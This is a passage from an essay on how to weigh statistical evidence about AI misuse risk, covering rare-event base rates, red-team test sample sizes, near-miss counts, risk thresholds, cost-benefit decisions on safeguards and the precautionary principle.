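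Analysts could make the same mistake with AI. If the baseline is 0.01 biological attacks a year and AI adds another 0.01, the rate doubles. An analyst who used the upper limit of 0.75 as the baseline, to be cautious, would report an increase of about 1%.

### Why a clean record says so little

Most years pass without a rare disaster, whether or not AI has made one more likely. The forecasters surveyed about the laboratory trial put the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak at 0.3%, or at 1.3% if half the beginners in a repeat of the trial finished. The chance of four years without such an outbreak is 99% at the lower risk and 95% at the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely should still give the higher one a 49% chance after four years without an outbreak. If an outbreak had occurred in those years, that chance would be 81%.

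Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a similar calculation to show that finding no failures in safety tests of an AI model can be strong evidence about common failures but almost worthless for rare ones. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and both rates seem equally likely. If it gives no harmful answers in 520 tests, the chance that the higher rate is correct falls from 50% to 7%. If both possible rates are ten times lower, the same result reduces that chance only to 44%, while one harmful answer in the 520 tests would raise it to 61%.

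Counting less serious events can help when serious ones are rare. Kaur notes that a stricter scoring rule, which also flags borderline answers, records failures at a higher rate, so finding none is more informative. The equivalent for attacks is to count near misses and earlier stages, such as plots that the police stopped.

Suppose the authorities learn of 20 serious attack attempts a year and one in a hundred succeeds, which makes 0.2 successful attacks a year. If attempts rise to 40 after the release of a new model, one year of data is enough to show an increase larger than chance would normally produce. Detecting the same doubling in successful attacks would take about 120 years of records before the release and another 120 after it, according to the formula for trial sizes adapted to yearly counts.

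Counts of near misses can show whether successful misuse is rising only if the share of attempts that succeed stays the same. AI might attract beginners who start and then fail, which could double attempts without adding any successes. It might instead help people avoid the mistakes that used to get them caught, so recorded attempts would fall even as the danger rose. Trials can test how far people get from each stage, which is one reason to use them alongside counts of near misses.

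It is even harder to estimate the frequency of large attacks from small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that astronomers can estimate the frequency of huge asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones because they can model how frequency changes with size. Attacks depend on people's decisions and on changing technology, so any pattern among past attacks is a less reliable guide to much larger ones. Estimating the likelihood of the power-grid attack that GovAI has studied would mean extrapolating to an attack about 10,000 times as disruptive as any on record.

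### Which evidence should count most for which harm

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center receives about a million complaints a year. If complaints were independent, random variation in the total would be only about 0.1%. Nearly all the uncertainty about fraud therefore comes from reporting habits and other causes, which researchers can study with surveys and comparison series. Estimates for fraud should rely mainly on incident data, with trials helping to explain which factor changed.

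Anterola and colleagues note that none of the three parts of their calculation (the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per attack) has been observable for sophisticated modern biological attacks. A simulation of total harm therefore can't be tested against past events, however carefully experts choose its inputs. Estimates have to rely mainly on trials and simulation, with near misses as a partial check. Existing tests mostly cover knowledge and planning, and Anterola and colleagues find no agreed test for some of the later practical stages. If a simulation estimates little total harm, that result may depend on assuming that those stages remain difficult.

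Large computer worms fall in between. Two worms since 2009 have each done at least $1 billion of damage. With only two events, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about one every 70 years to almost one every two years. That range is narrow enough to reject a simulation that predicts five a year, but too wide to show whether AI has doubled the rate.

### Thresholds set in advance

Some industries decide how much risk is acceptable before they assess a particular product. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

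A risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is tolerable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates, and estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the thresholds to make decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticizes capability thresholds for often neglecting outside factors such as the threat landscape. If twice as many people want to commit an attack, the risk rises even though the model is no more capable.

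*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends tying thresholds to decision points for halting development, restricting release or investing more in protection. Otherwise, crossing a threshold may not lead to any action.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, experts in several weapon categories sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as highly as instructions written by an expert, but only one category met the study's stricter definition of material uplift. A company that chose between those measures after seeing the results could have reported either a widespread problem or a narrow one.

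Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Of two models released in April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Claude Mythos Preview, in the more recent of two evaluations, in 6 of 10. The rule requires extra safeguards when the lower confidence limit for the completion rate is above zero, so that the decision doesn't depend on one lucky run. However, a single success always puts that limit above zero. If the rule required a lower limit above 5%, Mythos Preview (26%) would need the extra safeguards and GPT-5.5 (about 3%) would not. One success may be enough reason to act, since it proves that the model can complete the attack, but then the confidence limit adds nothing.

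### Weighing the two errors

A regulator can act too late or act unnecessarily. If safeguards would prevent all the added harm, they are worth their cost when:

probability that the effect is real > cost of safeguards / harm if the effect is real

Suppose safeguards cost $40 million, including what legitimate users lose, and a real effect would cause $200 million of harm. The regulator should then act if the probability of a real effect is above 20%, or above 40% if safeguards would prevent only half the harm. These thresholds don't depend on the 5% significance level, so a finding of "no significant effect" isn't by itself a reason to do nothing.

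The regulator can use the same numbers to decide whether another study is worth running. Suppose it currently thinks there is a 30% chance that the effect is real. Acting costs $40 million, while not acting has an expected cost of $60 million, so without more evidence the regulator should act. Suppose also that there are two possible trials, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| | Trial with 80% power | Trial with 36% power |
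|---|---|---|
| Chance of a real effect after a positive result | 87% | 76% |
| Chance of a real effect after a negative result | 8% | 22% |
| Decision after a negative result | Don't act | Act anyway |
| Expected cost, leaving out the trial itself | $23 million | $40 million |

The stronger trial saves an expected $17 million, far more than the $1.9 million the laboratory trial cost. The weaker trial saves nothing, because the regulator would act whatever the result. It has 36% power, the same as the laboratory trial had to detect a doubling of the odds. The laboratory trial was still useful for ruling out larger effects, but repeating it at the same size could easily leave a decision like this one unchanged.

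The calculation leaves out delay. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that the time and expense of laboratory studies put a hard limit on their role in the continuing assessment of AI risk. If the model is already public, some of the harm a trial could have prevented may happen before the trial ends.

Triangulation can also help researchers choose the next study. Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith (2025), in *Evidence triangulation in health research*, advise researchers to identify the main weakness of the existing evidence and look for evidence that doesn't share it. After several trials of beginners, the next study could be a survey of offenders, even if its answers were less precise.

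### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Under the precautionary principle, as Hughes and colleagues describe it, regulators and developers should anticipate harms before they become widespread. The case for it is strongest when the harm is catastrophic and the decision is hard to reverse, as with the release of a model's weights. Waiting for incidents would mean acting only after people had been harmed, and the absence of incidents until then provides little reassurance.

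According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could meaningfully help novices create biological or chemical threats, but treated the model as if it could. Anthropic made a similar provisional decision about Claude Opus 4.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against basing policy on speculative probabilities. They say a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify the restriction to the people it burdens, such as users of open-weight models, and that a forecaster's guess isn't sufficient justification, even if the forecaster has a good track record. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. By one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate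 rare risks without anyone finding out.

Their argument is about human extinction, and it is weaker for misuse that leaves a record. It gives little reason to doubt a well-supported estimate for fraud, but good reason to doubt a precise probability of a biological attack. Hughes and colleagues add that exaggerated fears can lead to rules that only large, established companies can afford to follow.

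A decision not to act also depends on a judgement about the risk, so refusing to use uncertain estimates doesn't avoid the problem. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts, along with a probability, how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong it is that it won't. Two experts may both say 25%, one because they see solid evidence on both sides and the other because they see hardly any on either. The second expert's estimate should move much further when new evidence arrives, so research is more useful when evidence is scarce.

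The two positions conflict less when a precaution has minor drawbacks and can be reversed. Closer monitoring, or a few months of restricted access, can be reasonable on weak evidence. A permanent ban on open weights needs a much stronger case, because its drawbacks continue even if the feared effect never appears. A temporary restriction should come with a review date and a statement of which results would end it. Otherwise it can become permanent because nobody can prove that a rare event won't happen.
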